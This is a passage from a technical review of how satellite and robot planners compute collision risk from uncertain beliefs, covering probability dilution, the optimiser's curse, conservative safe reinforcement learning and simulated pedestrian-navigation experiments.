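This result is consistent with the earlier proof that a correct belief is calibrated. Imagine a million encounters with S = 10R, in which the true positions are spread evenly over a circle of radius 100R. One in 10,000 is a collision, so there are 100 collisions. At the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, the analyst raises the alarm in about 48,600 encounters, and 91 of those encounters are collisions. That is 0.19%, which is also the average probability that the analyst computed for them. The belief is calibrated, but in all 100 collisions the analyst was at least 99.5% sure of a miss.

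Calibration is an average over many encounters, whereas the false confidence theorem is about one pair of objects on one true course, tracked repeatedly with new errors each time. An operator needs the calibrated figure to know the fleet's overall risk, but the alarm rate matters more for judging whether the warnings would stop a collision.

Even the calibration assumes that true positions are spread evenly. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation is Bayes' rule with exactly this prior, and that the prior went unstated for years. Taken literally, an even prior over an infinite plane gives infinitely more weight to misses than to collisions. They argue that such a prior may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but that this doesn't make it the real frequency of close approaches.

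The researchers tried to check the even prior by comparing two satellites' accumulated collision probabilities from 2021 to 2024 with estimates from a model that treats debris like a gas. The two agreed closely for NOAA 20. For ICESat-2, the accumulated probability was much higher than the model's estimate, so at least one of them must be wrong. This surprised the researchers, who expected the even prior to understate the risk. They also tried to estimate the prior from Hubble Space Telescope records, but the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their implementation.

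Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that anyone with real prior information should use it, but objects to priors chosen because no such information exists. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether assuming an even spread of positions reflects knowledge about orbits or is a convention.

### Manoeuvring unless the data rule out a collision

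Balch and colleagues propose that the analyst draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position that contains the true position with a known frequency. The satellite manoeuvres if the ellipsoids overlap, regardless of the collision probability.

An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations in each direction contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. If two objects are going to collide and both are inside their ellipsoids, the ellipsoids must overlap or come within R of each other, which the rule should count as an overlap. The rule can therefore miss a collision only if at least one object is outside its ellipsoid, which happens at most 0.227% of the time, even if the two tracking errors are related. This figure limits the share of real collisions that the rule misses, so the chance of a collision in an ordinary encounter is far lower. The guarantee requires normally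 distributed errors without bias, and Balch and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail if the prediction looks too far ahead or uses too little data.

Under the rule, confidence in a collision and confidence in a miss also need not add up to 100%, as probabilities must. When the ellipsoids overlap, the analyst has no positive confidence in either a collision or a miss, whereas a 0.5% probability of a collision implies a 99.5% probability of a miss.

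Elkantassi and Davison, in *Space Oddity* (2021), reach a similar rule through a statistical test that assumes a collision unless the estimate would be very unlikely in a real one. For a head-on collision, the p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least as far out as D, is exp(−D²/2S²). The computed collision probability is roughly this p-value multiplied by the ceiling. Using a fixed threshold on the collision probability is therefore the same test, except that the accepted chance of missing a collision grows with the square of S instead of staying constant, as it does with a fixed threshold on the p-value.

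The drawback is the large number of manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues applied three rules to about 11,000 close approaches of twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how many approaches would have required action under each rule. Salvatore Alfano's "maximum probability" rule replaces a diluted probability with the peak value for the same estimated miss distance.

| Time before closest approach | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | 95% ellipse touches the collision circle |
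|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) repeated the exercise on records from late 2018 to the end of 2023. For satellites at 600 to 800 km, a rule based on three-standard-deviation ellipses would require 75 to 90 manoeuvres per spacecraft per year, compared with 1 or 2 under the probability rule. At 350 to 500 km, where air drag makes orbits harder to predict, the ellipse rule would require 229 to 248, compared with 7 or 8. Balch and colleagues suggest that operators who find an overlap several days ahead should first gather more tracking data, which would shrink the ellipsoids and make some of these manoeuvres unnecessary.

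Morris and colleagues report a preliminary NASA estimate that using the p-value test with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would lead to about eight times as many manoeuvres. That threshold would catch 99.99% of head-on collisions. They add that a threshold of 0.1 or higher would still match or beat the current detection rate of the collision probability.

Alfano's rule is much less burdensome but recovers only part of the loss. At S = 100R, the ordinary rule with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 can never raise an alarm. With the same threshold, Alfano's rule, which uses the maximum probability, raises an alarm only when the estimated miss distance is below about 61R. In a head-on collision, the estimate would be that close only 17% of the time.

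### What statisticians replied

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accepted that the standard calculation misleads but blamed the way analysts convert positions into a distance. Tracking errors in two directions tend to make the estimated distance too large, and its square exceeds the squared true distance by 2S² on average. The belief based on an even prior then adds another 2S² instead of subtracting the excess.

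They recommend a confidence distribution for the distance itself. To find the confidence that the true distance is at most δ, they suppose it is exactly δ and calculate the probability of an estimate at least as large as the one observed. In a simulation with R = 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so that the satellites just collide, the standard method's confidence in a miss rose as the noise increased. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of the simulated cases, whatever the noise. For an estimated distance of 5 and S = 2.5, the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard method gives just under 5%.

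Martin, Balch and Ferson answered that false confidence affects confidence distributions too. Lee and Lee (2023) dispute this in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*. The confidence distribution for a distance can assign positive confidence to exactly zero, while the false confidence theorem assumes a bounded density, which rules this out. They show that if the objects are going to collide, the method will be at least 95% confident of a miss no more than 5% of the time. Other false statements, such as that the distance is not exactly 1, can still receive high confidence, but Lee and Lee argue that nobody needs protection from those.

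They also criticise the alternative that Martin and colleagues prefer, in which a collision and a miss can both receive little belief. If the true distance is exactly R, that method gives a collision zero belief half of the time. This is a good reason not to use the belief in a collision as an alarm, but it is not an objection to the ellipsoid rule, which requires a manoeuvre whenever a collision remains plausible.

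When tracking data are very poor, the confidence that the confidence distribution assigns to a collision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, however far apart the satellites really are. An operator who manoeuvred whenever that confidence exceeded 5% would therefore move in 95% of such encounters. Both remedies prevent false reassurance but cause many false alarms, because no calculation can supply the missing tracking data.

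### What NASA's analysts replied

Hejduk and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. They say that when the uncertainty is large and the computed probability is low, the correct reading is "no conclusion". But they think an operator should do nothing by default, because a manoeuvre interrupts the mission and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They therefore presume a miss until there is good evidence of a collision.

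Hejduk and Snow also argue that an encounter with inconclusive data adds only a little to a risk that operators already accept when they launch satellites. They cite estimates that about 500,000 pieces of debris 1 cm or larger are in orbit, and that trackers follow about 22,000 of them. One piece of that size can destroy most spacecraft. They add that, with poor data, it may be unclear which manoeuvre would make the satellite safer.

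Unavoidable risk is a weak reason for ignoring a risk that an operator could reduce. The number of manoeuvres is a much stronger reason, and the figures support NASA on this point. The analysts' position has since softened a little. Morris and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier defence, concluded that a fixed and known detection rate could be worth the additional manoeuvres, especially for large constellations that steer themselves.

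### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had been dead for more than a decade. It was the first known collision between two satellites. CelesTrak, a website that publishes orbital data, ran a warning service called SOCRATES, which listed predicted approaches within 5 km for the week ahead. According to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), the last report before the collision, issued less than two hours earlier, predicted that the satellites would miss by 584 m and ranked the encounter 152nd.

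The service had listed the encounter in all 14 reports that week, with predicted distances between 117 m and 1.812 km and ranks between 11th and 1,611th. Kelso (2009), in *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision*, notes that each week's reports contained between 1,007 and 1,095 approaches for the Iridium fleet alone. He concludes that nobody could have picked out this one using the public orbital data.

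The case shows that a miss of several hundred metres, predicted from poor data, can turn out to be a direct hit. It is weaker evidence about dilution, because both accounts give predicted distances and rankings but no collision probability for the encounter. If the combined radius was 10 m, the probability calculated from an estimate of 584 m could not have been above about 1 in 9,300, whatever the value of S. It would have exceeded today's threshold of 1 in 10,000 only if S had been between roughly 340 m and 510 m.

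Kelso wrote that satellite operators and governments held more accurate orbital data than was publicly available, and he argued that they should share it. Until they did, he wrote, nobody would know whether sharing alone would have made this encounter stand out.

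## Why does optimising against the belief widen the gap?

The satellite analysts computed their collision probabilities correctly from the data they had, but a robot's belief is usually only approximate. The robot uses that belief to compare many plans and carries out one that looks good. Errors in the belief that would cancel out over all the plans do not cancel out over the plans that look best.

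### What an approximate belief leaves out

A particle filter estimates the probability of a hazard as the share of its samples that contain the hazard. If the true probability is 0.001 and the filter draws 1,000 independent samples, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none contains the hazard, which makes the computed cost zero. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 samples, the same as the number of violation-free runs needed to support a 0.1% limit.

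The estimate is still right on average. The filter finds no hazard sample 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and two or more the rest of the time, and the average estimate is 0.1%. But if the robot acts only when its computed risk is below 0.05%, it acts only in the 37% of cases with no hazard sample, where it computes a risk of zero when the true risk is 0.1%.

The loss can also persist. Suppose the robot at the kerb keeps 100 samples, ten of them with a vehicle, and resamples after a first reading of "clear". About 9% of the time, no sample with a vehicle survives. If the next reading is "blocked", an exact filter would compute a 16.5% chance of a vehicle, but the robot's filter still computes zero, because the correction step multiplies an estimate that is already zero.

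Many other filters keep only a mean and a variance and treat the belief as a normal distribution. If the real errors are occasionally much larger than usual, the computed risk can be hundreds of times too low, as with the filter that is five standard deviations off once in a thousand steps.

A Gaussian belief can even make the riskier of two plans look safer. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the robot's path, with a standard deviation of 20 cm in each case. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred on the path itself, where the obstacle almost certainly isn't. If a collision means passing within 50 cm of the obstacle, the Gaussian belief gives a 20% risk for going straight ahead and 12% for moving 2 m to the right. The true risks are almost zero for going straight ahead and 49% for moving right.

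Other agents keep a short window of recent readings and actions. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that a policy's cost computed from a window of l steps differs from its true expected cost by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly old information stops mattering. When two beliefs are updated with the same action and reading, the distance between them shrinks to at most 1 − κ times its previous value. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound for a four-step window is 12.5, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 10. For an eleven-step window, the bound is below 0.1. If a designer lowers the limit by the bound, δ(l), any policy that meets the lowered limit on the window model also meets the original limit in reality. But long windows need a lot of memory, and even in the paper's small grid world, with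 five possible readings and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ eleven-step windows. The guarantee for learning covers the average cost of all the policies tried in training, and the last policy can be worse than that average.

The kerb robot does not meet the condition on κ. Beliefs of 0.55% and 2.4% become 4.2% and 16.5% after a "blocked" reading, so the distance between them grows more than sixfold. If the robot can look as often as it likes, remembers only its last two readings, and crosses once both are "clear", it computes a risk of 0.55% every time it sets off. But the sensor will eventually miss any vehicle twice in a row, so the robot crosses in all 10,000 episodes and hits all 1,000 vehicles. With a full memory, the earlier "blocked" readings would have raised the computed risk.

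### What a learned state can lose

In a world model, one neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and another predicts how that list changes with the robot's actions. A third, the safety classifier, estimates from the latent state whether the situation is unsafe. If a designer writes down a state that includes temperature, the filter can represent uncertainty about it. A learned state may leave temperature out, and then it can't represent that uncertainty.

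*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test of a safety filter, a component that overrides a robot's planned action when it predicts danger. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. When the filter's world model used both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time. The ordinary image removed only an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. A simple classifier using that image was still right 87% of the time, because most of the images were safe. Its accuracy was 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

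In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that then caused one. The bottle was empty in half the training data, so even a calibrated camera-only model would have underestimated the risk, giving about a 50% chance to a movement that was sure to spill a full bottle. A model that also had a touch sensor gave a chance below 20% before a spill only once.

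*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem. If a safe state and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must make the same decision in both, so proving that the latent state stays safe does not prove that the real system does. The proof needs a margin for how much safety can vary among the real states that share a latent state. Without that margin, a filter can predict its latent state perfectly and still permit a violation.

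### Choosing among plans with noisy costs

Suppose a planner has 20 candidate policies, and the true expected cost of each is 1.2 times the limit. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 times the limit. A policy passes if its estimate is within the limit, which takes an error of at least one standard deviation in its favour. Each policy has a 16% chance of that, and the chance that at least one passes is

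1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

The table gives costs as multiples of the limit.

| Candidate policies | Chance that at least one passes | Average of the lowest estimate | True cost of every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.70 | 1.2 |

A more thorough search finds policies that look safer but are not. The cost estimates are unbiased before selection, but the policies that pass have an average estimate of about 0.89, which understates their cost by about 0.3 of the limit.

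Adding safe candidates may not help. Suppose ten of the 20 policies have a true safety cost of 0.8 times the limit and the other ten have a true cost of 1.2 times the limit. If the planner picks the highest-reward policy that passes the safety check, and the riskier policies earn more, it picks an unsafe one whenever any of them passes, which happens 82% of the time. Riskier policies often do earn more. At the kerb, for example, the robot gets across more often if it waits for fewer "clear" readings.

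Errors can arise even with a perfect model. Suppose the planner at the kerb has one and estimates the cost of each policy from 250 simulated episodes. A policy with a 2% risk per episode, twice the limit, has a 12% chance of producing two or fewer collisions, which is few enough to pass. If the planner tries 20 such policies, at least one will pass 93% of the time. With 2,500 simulated episodes per policy, at least one would pass less than 1% of the time.

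### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short, and it works for costs too. The policy with the lowest estimate has, by definition, an estimate no higher than that of the truly cheapest policy, and a true cost no lower. Therefore

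estimate − true cost (chosen policy) ≤ estimate − true cost (cheapest policy)

The right side is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased, so the left side is zero or negative on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the examples from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper. With three options of equal true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. It is smaller when the true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often, but the 2006 paper overstated this reduction. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler changed to 0.54 in their *Correction to* the paper (2007).

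Errors that all the policies share do not cause the curse. If the estimates for the 20 policies rise and fall together, either all of them pass or none does, and the chance that any passes drops from 97% to 16%. A wrong sensor model often produces shared errors. It may make every policy look safer by a similar amount, which creates a gap, but searching through more policies does not widen it.

The curse also disappears if the planner uses the expected true cost given all its data instead of the raw estimate. The choice then depends only on data that the expectation already takes into account, so the chosen policy costs on average what the planner computed. The earlier proof that planned cost equals true expected cost uses the same step. A planner with a correct model and an exact filter can therefore search a million plans without creating a gap. When the model or filter is approximate, the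 search tends to favour plans whose costs are underestimated.

To compute this expected cost, the planner needs to know how true costs vary among candidates. Suppose they are normally distributed around 1.2 times the limit with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the errors. The expected true cost is then halfway between the estimate and 1.2, so a policy passes only if its estimate is 0.8 or lower. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also points out that the remedy fails if the assumed distribution is wrong. A planner that wrongly centred it on 0.8 would pass every policy with an estimate up to 1.2, and so would accept half of the 20 unsafe policies instead of 16%.

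The same article describes a remedy that doesn't need a prior, which is to choose the policy with one set of estimates and then re-estimate its cost with independent data. The new estimate is unbiased because it played no part in the choice. But if the planner can try the next candidate after a failure, it is selecting on the new estimates too. The chance that at least one of the 20 unsafe policies passes two independent tests is still 40%.

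### Learned costs during training

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step. The agent learns a cost value, an estimate of the total future cost of each action in each state, and updates it using the lowest estimate in the next state. If three actions always have equal true costs and each estimate has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, taking the minimum understates the cost by 0.85 on average. The next update carries this error forward, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the understatement accumulates to about 7.7.

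In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this in simulated robots by comparing the learned cost values with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Two standard methods consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments. The paper treats the state as fully observed, so a filter did not cause the underestimation. Selection may not be the only cause, because estimates that start near zero and lag behind the real costs would look similar.

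One remedy stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and raises the estimated cost of states that resemble them. With this change, the bias moved close to zero and violations during training fell. Adding a fixed amount to the estimated cost of every state worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Where the extra cost is added seems to matter more than how much is added.

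A learned model gives the planner more errors to exploit. The model is most accurate where training data is plentiful, but a planner optimising its objective can choose plans that leave those regions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a learned model that, outside its training data, predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure back to a safe state. A planner that relies on this prediction will treat heading into danger as a safe plan.

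### Penalising uncertainty

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) proposed CAP, a method that adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model might be wrong. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error for every state and action, any policy that meets the cost limit with the penalty included also meets it in reality. This holds however hard the planner searches, because the bound covers every policy.

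A penalty large enough to prove this is usually too large to use. In a world with 64 states and four actions, the paper's formula needs about 7,900 visits to each pair of state and action before its 95%-confidence bound on the model's error falls to 0.1. One training run in the paper's 64-state grid collected 15,000 samples in total. The paper therefore uses a smaller penalty, multiplied by a factor κ (unrelated to the κ for short memories) that rises when the real cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

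In 100 random grid worlds, CAP never produced a policy that broke the cost limit during training. With no penalty, the planner found a nearly optimal policy but broke the limit most often during training. With fixed penalties, the average cost across grids was within the limit from the second round, yet the number of policies that broke the limit kept growing. The same penalty was too small for some grids and too large for others.

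On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in 1.7 of 100 training episodes on average. On a racing task that used images and allowed no skidding, the car skidded in about 93 of 200. The adaptive factor learns from real costs, so on a task like this the penalty increases only after the car skids.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) instead introduces LAMBDA, a method that samples five models that fit the data, predicts a policy's cost in each and uses the highest prediction. If the planner had five independent cost estimates for each of the 20 unsafe policies, at least one policy would still pass 22% of the time if it averaged them, but only 0.2% of the time if it used the highest.

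However, safe policies can fail too. A policy whose true cost is 0.9 times the limit would pass only 16% of the time. The calculation also assumes independent errors, but models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If all five were wrong in the same way, the chance that an unsafe policy passes would return to 97%.

LAMBDA was the only method in the comparison that stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks of a standard simulated benchmark, using only camera images. It also found safer policies than a version that averaged the five models. On one task, which involved pushing a box, it met the cost limit but failed to learn the task, which As and colleagues attribute to how little of the scene the robot could observe.

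*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. If the set contains the true next state, as the paper explicitly assumes, an action that is safe for every state in the set is safe in reality. The agent collects data only where it already knows it is safe, so its sets for other places depend on an assumption about how smoothly the environment varies. The agent broke no constraints on classic control tasks, which are much simpler than driving or cooking.

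Any check of such a model should look at the plans the planner selects. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated on average but badly calibrated on those plans, because the planner repeatedly picks the predictions that look most attractive. They found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence in hazardous situations and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

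### Hazards that the designer left out

These penalties don't help with hazards that the cost function leaves out. If the kerb robot's designer forgot about bicycles, hitting one has zero cost in every model the planner might sample, so the worst-case cost is also zero. If the planner finds a quick route through a cycle lane, it will use it. Optimisation then makes the robot more dangerous without creating a gap between planned and true cost.

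An evaluator can tell the two failures apart by running the policy in the real environment, or an accurate simulator, and adding up the costs given by the designer's cost function. If the total is higher than planned, the model underestimated the cost. If the total matches the plan but people are still getting hurt, the cost function is incomplete.

Errors in the agent's belief are harder to separate from errors in the cost specification when the agent also learns the cost function, as in the extension to world models in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). The model then includes the agent's uncertainty about the cost, and the planner can allow for it. In the rice experiment, people defined a failure as more than five visible grains outside the bottle. A model that rates such a spill as unlikely underestimates a cost that the designers specified. If the robot cracked the bottle without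 spilling any rice, the label would still be "safe", and more training on those labels would make the model more certain that cracking the bottle is safe.

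## What have experiments and accidents shown?

Serfling and colleagues found no earlier study that had systematically compared a robot's collisions with the risk its motion planner had computed while driving it. They made this comparison in simulation and also deliberately distorted the robot's confidence.

### A robot among pedestrians

In the simulation, a small wheeled robot drives 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide while pedestrians walk past it or cross in front of it. The corridor has no landmarks, so errors in the robot's estimate of its own position build up. Twenty times a second, the planner generates 400 candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimates the probability of a collision at each step. This probability combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about where each pedestrian will be. The planner rejects paths whose risk is above a threshold, penalises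 the others in proportion to their risk, and steers by a weighted average of the remaining paths.

Serfling and colleagues made each of these uncertainties too small or too large. For overconfident predictions, they cut the initial variance in the filter that tracks pedestrians to a hundredth of its default. For underconfident ones, they raised it to five times the default and inflated the predicted variance by 20% at each step. They changed the uncertainty in the robot's estimate of its own position by adjusting the noise settings of its localisation software. They ran every combination at least 100 times at each of three levels of crowding. In the densest scene, they also compared the reported uncertainties with the actual errors to confirm that the settings had the intended effect.

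The table shows that scene, which apparently had nine pedestrians crossing and nine passing. The predicted risk is the average probability the planner gave to a collision at the next step, a twentieth of a second ahead. A time step counts as contact if the robot and a pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart.

| Pedestrian prediction | Robot's localisation | Predicted risk | Time steps in contact | Runs that reached the goal | Average speed |
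|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s |
| Default | Default | not reported | 4.2% | 78.0% | 0.79 m/s |

In all 12 combinations of confidence and crowding, the robot was in contact with a pedestrian more often than predicted. With overconfident predictions, it was in contact roughly 50 to 130 times as often as predicted. The gap was smaller in the other cases.

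The log loss gives a rough idea of the risk the planner computed during contact. When the prediction and localisation uncertainties were both too small, the log loss averaged 1.04 per time step. Nearly all of that came from the 4.8% of steps in contact, so each of those steps added about 21.6 on average, which corresponds to a predicted risk of less than one in a billion. In the most cautious setting, with underconfident predictions and overconfident localisation, the same calculation gives a predicted risk of about 5%, which is still low because contact had usually already begun.

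Overconfidence may not be the only cause. According to the paper's formulas, the planner counts a collision when a pedestrian's centre is inside a square that extends 0.4 m from the robot's centre on each side, but the evaluation counts every pedestrian within 0.8 m, an area about three times as large. If the software follows the formulas, a pedestrian whom the robot has located precisely, 60 cm away, counts as a collision in the evaluation but not in the planner. A predicted risk near zero would then be correct under the planner's definition. With a spread-out belief, the planner's probability would be about a third of the evaluation's, which is enough to explain the 2.6-fold shortfall in the most cautious setting. The mismatch affects every row, so the differences between rows are better evidence than the size of the gap in any one of them.

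### When more uncertainty made the robot bolder

Serfling and colleagues started from the most cautious setting, which already inflated one uncertainty, and inflated the localisation uncertainty as well. The success rate fell from 95.4% to 67.3% and the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, even though its predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%. They attribute this to probability dilution, the effect already familiar from satellites, in which a wider belief puts less probability on any particular collision.

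They didn't test that explanation, and their results complicate it. Inflating the localisation uncertainty did even more damage when the predictions were overconfident, cutting the success rate from 87.7% to 47.3%, although only one of that robot's uncertainties was inflated. Both settings with overconfident localisation did better than the default, while both with underconfident localisation did worse. The noise settings also control how widely the localisation software scatters its samples after each movement, so raising them may have made the position estimate less accurate as well as less certain. Recomputing the risk of the same recorded paths under different uncertainties would distinguish the two explanations, because the true positions would stay fixed.

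Some dilution almost certainly occurs at the end of the forecast. If the 20% inflation compounds over all 40 steps, as the paper's formula implies, it multiplies the variance by almost 1,500. A pedestrian's predicted position two seconds ahead then has a standard deviation of more than 8 m, in a corridor 6 m wide. Even if the forecast centred all 18 pedestrians on the robot's path, the computed collision probability at that step would be only about 2.5%. The most cautious setting, where the robot did best, had the same dilution, so dilution alone can't explain the fall in the success rate.

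The paper is also unclear about how much collision risk the planner was meant to tolerate. One formula limits the collision probability to 1 − σ, and another rejects a candidate only if its collision probability is above σ. Since σ is 0.95, the limit is 5% under the first formula and 95% under the second. A limit of 95% would almost never reject a candidate, so only the penalty on risky paths would keep the robot away from people. If the limit was 5%, the robot was still much less safe than it computed, but all the contact rates in the table are close to the limit and only one is above it.

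The contact rates, speeds and predicted risks are averages over successful runs only, meaning those in which the robot came within 2 m of its goal, whether or not it touched anyone on the way. The 5.3% contact rate therefore leaves out more than half of the runs with that setting. The 0.8 m contact distance allows half a metre for the pedestrian's radius, so many contacts would have been near misses. The pedestrians followed a fixed rule for how people avoid each other, and Serfling and colleagues plan to repeat the work on physical robots.

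Accounting for uncertainty still helped in the densest scene. With the default settings, the planner reached its goal in 78.0% of runs, compared with 50.4% for a similar planner that treated the robot's own position as known and 47.8% for one without any collision probabilities.

### Planners that break their limits less often than allowed

Serfling and colleagues note that earlier studies often found collision rates well below the limit. For example, in *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning*, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2019) simulated a car travelling at 50 km/h as an oncoming car turns left across its lane. The planner has only an uncertain prediction of the other car's turn, and its constraint limits the probability of a collision over the next four seconds to 5%.

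The planner estimates the uncertainty from sample trajectories of the other car. One version used 5,000 samples and treated the estimates as exact. Two others added a margin for error, one with 5,000 samples and one with 500. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour solved the problem 100 times and tested the plans on 100,000 new trajectories. The version without a margin broke the constraint about 0.3% of the time. The versions with margins never did, because they made the car brake sharply.

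The low rate comes partly from how the planner divides the 5% allowance. It splits the allowance equally between 40 conditions, one for each of the other car's four sides at each of ten moments, so each condition gets 0.125%. The planned path only has to stay beyond one side at a given moment to miss the other car, so the planner switches off the other three conditions and their shares go unused. That leaves a total of 1.25% at most. Adding up the risks at separate moments also counts a collision more than once if it lasts for several of them. The plan also fixes all of the car's accelerations in advance, so it has to allow for every turn the other car might make instead of reacting to the one it makes.

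The same paper has an example without this slack. A planner must choose the smallest number that is at least as large as a normally distributed quantity 95% of the time. It estimates the mean and variance from 100 samples and treats them as exact. In about 51% of 10,000 repetitions, its choice had a true violation rate above the 5% limit, and with 100,000 samples this still happened about half the time. The breaches were usually small, since the true rate typically lies between 3.6% and 6.8% with 100 samples and within 0.05 percentage points of 5% with 100,000. A plan exactly at an estimated limit will exceed the true limit about half the time. The driving planner also treated its estimates as exact, but the slack hid the error.

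This slack also limits what we can learn about a belief from a good safety record. The car that broke its constraint 0.3% of the time could have faced a risk 16 times as high and still stayed within its 5% limit. Its designers could have had a badly wrong model of other drivers and seen no sign of it in the violation rate.

### Using up the slack

Too much caution also causes problems. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) simulated a mobile robot following a path that pedestrians freely crossed. With a limit of 5% on the collision probability at each step, the robot stopped for more than two seconds in 11% to 21% of runs, depending on the scene. The highest risk at any step of its planned paths was 0.9% to 2.3%, less than half the limit.

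The remedy runs three planners in parallel, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. After each cycle, the software estimates the highest collision probability along each planned path. The robot then follows the least conservative plan whose estimate is below 5%, or brakes if there is none. The table shows the highest estimated risk over 100 runs in each scene. In the mixed scenes, pedestrians sometimes change direction, so the belief about where they will go has several peaks.

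| Planner's limit per step | 6 pedestrians, simple motion | 10 pedestrians, simple motion | 6 pedestrians, mixed motion | 10 pedestrians, mixed motion | Runs with a crash, last scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Boldest plan estimated below 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 2% |

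In the last scene, the combined method finished 12% faster than the planner with the 5% limit and halved the number of standstills. It crashed in two runs instead of one, but that difference is too small to be meaningful in 100 runs. The estimated risks can't be compared directly with the crashes, because the risks apply to a single step of a plan and the crashes are counted over a whole run of 16 to 18 seconds.

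The estimates in the table are belief costs, calculated from the predicted distribution of each pedestrian's position. The combined method keeps its 5% limit only if those predictions are right. The cautious planner had at least a twofold margin for prediction errors, and the combined method uses most of that margin to go faster. A designer who wants the extra speed should therefore have better evidence for the predictions than the cautious planner would have needed. Mustafa and colleagues leave biased predictions to future work.

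### Safety filters in a world that matches the model

Vahs and colleagues tested their safety filter against two existing planners for constrained POMDPs, both of which search a tree of possible actions and readings. They used two simulated tasks, with 100 runs each from random starting positions.

In the first task, Lightdark, the robot starts at an unknown point on a line 20 m long and has to stop within 1 m of the centre. An unsafe region begins at one end. The robot's sensor is most accurate at the edge of that region, so the robot has to approach the region to find its own position. In the second task, Antenna, the robot moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance from an antenna, which leaves it with an oddly shaped belief.

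Vahs and colleagues also tested parts of their controller separately. The simplest version steers by the average of its belief. The two additions are a component that gathers information about the robot's position and the safety filter.

| Controller | Lightdark: entered unsafe region | Lightdark: reached goal | Antenna: entered unsafe region | Antenna: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW (tree search), 1 s steps | 31% | 72% | not tested | not tested |
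| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s steps | 14% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW (tree search), 1 s steps | 65% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
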